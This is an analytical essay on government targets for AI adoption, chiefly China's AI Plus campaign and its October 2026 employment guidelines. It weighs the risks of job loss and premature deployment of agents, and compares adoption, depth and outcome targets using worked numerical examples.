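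Suppose a company pays a worker 100,000 yuan a year to answer customers' emails. If an AI agent does the same job for 97,000, the worker loses the job and the company saves 3,000. If the agent costs 40,000, the company saves 60,000, which it can spend on lower prices, higher wages or new staff. One worker loses a job in both cases, but the cheaper agent frees 20 times as much money to pay for new work. Both agents count equally toward a target for the adoption rate, and a subsidy could lead the company to buy the first one even if it cost slightly more than the worker.

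Studies in Denmark and South Korea have not found that AI reduces overall employment, though much of their data predates capable agents. However, Farquharson finds that nearly all Chinese economists expect AI adoption to hit employment hard in the short term. Many fear a vicious circle in which people who lose their jobs spend less, prices fall, and firms respond by replacing more workers. One warns that social security reforms could take ten to twenty years, long enough for falling prices to become entrenched.

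The planners' best reply to concerns about job losses is that an ageing country may need fewer jobs. But workers who lose jobs in one place can't necessarily fill shortages in another, and older people may buy fewer services.

In October 2026 the Chinese government called for more caution. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports 18 tasks for making AI adoption more worker-friendly. In the full text of the guidelines, the State Council's General Office tells officials to introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and to be careful about its scope, intensity and pace in labour-intensive industries. It encourages firms to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them find other work. Officials must also assess the risk to employment when they review certain AI projects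 that could cause large job losses.

The General Office still wants officials to press on with AI Plus, and Farquharson thinks the policy strongly favours diffusion. But he notes that such a clear official call to slow adoption is new. That call is hard to reconcile with a single adoption target for the whole economy. A clothing factory that delays its AI system to protect jobs would be following the October guidelines while holding down the adoption rate that is supposed to pass 70%.

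Fast adoption can also put AI systems into use before security standards for them are in place. If every province met its quota in China's 2026 campaign for industrial AI, the country would have at least 2,790 specialized models and agents in use by the end of November. The mandatory standard on basic security for agents is due about 13 months after that. Existing laws on data and cybersecurity apply in the meantime, and the gap doesn't prove that anyone has been harmed. But developers who build agents now may have to redesign them after factories and public services have come to depend on them.

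Waiting for complete rules also delays the discovery of some faults, which people find only when they use a system for real work. That is a good reason to start early with tasks where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, such as drafting a meeting schedule, but a poor reason to hurry the use of an agent that controls machinery. The best speed therefore varies from task to task, and a single national deadline doesn't allow for this.

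### Targets for depth, for outcomes, or none

Even if rapid adoption caused no problems, the best adoption rate would probably be below 100%. Suppose all firms are the same size, the firm best suited to AI gains 8% from it, the least suited loses 2%, and the others fall evenly in between. These figures include costs to other people. The average gain across the economy is then highest when the best-suited 80% of firms use AI, because use by the rest would produce a net loss.

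| Adoption rate | Average gain across all firms |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3.15% |
| 80% | 3.20% |
| 90% | 3.15% |
| 100% | 3.00% |

In this example, China's targets for 2027 and 2030 would produce the same gain. Better AI would raise the best rate, perhaps close to 100%, but no government knows what that rate is. This is a strong reason to aim for something other than maximal use.

| Policy | Example | What can go wrong |
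|---|---|---|
| Adoption target | 70% of manufacturers use AI | Firms buy tools they barely use |
| Depth target | 40% use AI in three core production tasks for a year | Staff use AI where it adds nothing |
| Outcome target | Patients get scan results in six days | Managers change how they count |
| Support for skills and data | Free courses and shared datasets | Courses teach skills that employers don't want |

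A target for depth would at least exclude firms that have bought only one chatbot licence, but officials would need better data to set such a target. Castellacci proposes recording each AI application separately, including whether it is new to the market, who built it, what type of AI it uses and what it is for. Its purpose may be to cut costs, serve customers better or search for new knowledge, and each of these is likely to have different effects. Only four of the 44 studies he reviewed recorded the purpose.

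Governments can make such a count, since the United States already has an inventory of 3,611 AI applications in federal agencies, but it would be a heavy burden for a small bakery. Depth is also still a measure of use, so a manager under pressure could meet the target by putting AI into tasks that people already do well.

Outcome targets avoid this problem because they don't require AI. Suppose a hospital takes ten days to give patients their scan results and wants to take six. AI that reads scans might save one day, while another radiologist would save three. An adoption target gives the hospital a reason to buy the AI first, whereas with an outcome target it would probably hire the radiologist first and then add the AI to save the remaining day.

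Outcome measures can mislead. A hospital could report shorter waits by counting them from a later point, without treating anyone sooner. Output per worker can rise because an employer dismisses its less productive workers. If ten workers produce 1,000 units and their employer dismisses two who produce 50 each, the other eight produce 900. Output per worker rises by 12.5% while total output falls by 10%. A government that uses this measure should also track employment and total output, especially if it worries about so-so automation.

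A government could also pay for what firms can't easily provide themselves, without setting a target for AI use. This option is closest to Ding's theory, and he cites the workforce programmes in America's CHIPS and Science Act as an example of long-term investment in skills. China's October guidelines contain similar measures, including free online courses, cheap and simple digital tools for small firms, and equal access to data and algorithms. Training can stay useful even if a particular AI product fails. Firms would also still decide whether to adopt AI, and they know their own work better than a ministry does.

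Public support can also go wrong. Farquharson reports that some Chinese social media users complain that state-backed training for data annotators leads to repetitive, badly paid work and certificates that employers don't value. Drezner doubts that politicians will invest in benefits that may take decades to arrive. Without any number, a government might not notice that a programme has failed. Britain could close its software voucher scheme within about a year because it had counted the vouchers.

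It could solve that last problem by measuring each programme instead of the whole country's AI use. Six months after a training course, officials could check how many participants use the training at work, and compare participants' pay and output with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. They could set targets for waiting times and errors in hospitals and other public services, which the state runs or pays for. Private firms are harder to direct, and the case for setting them a national adoption target is weakest because the state rarely knows which of them would gain from AI. Statisticians can still publish the adoption rate, as Eurostat does, without anyone's career depending on it.
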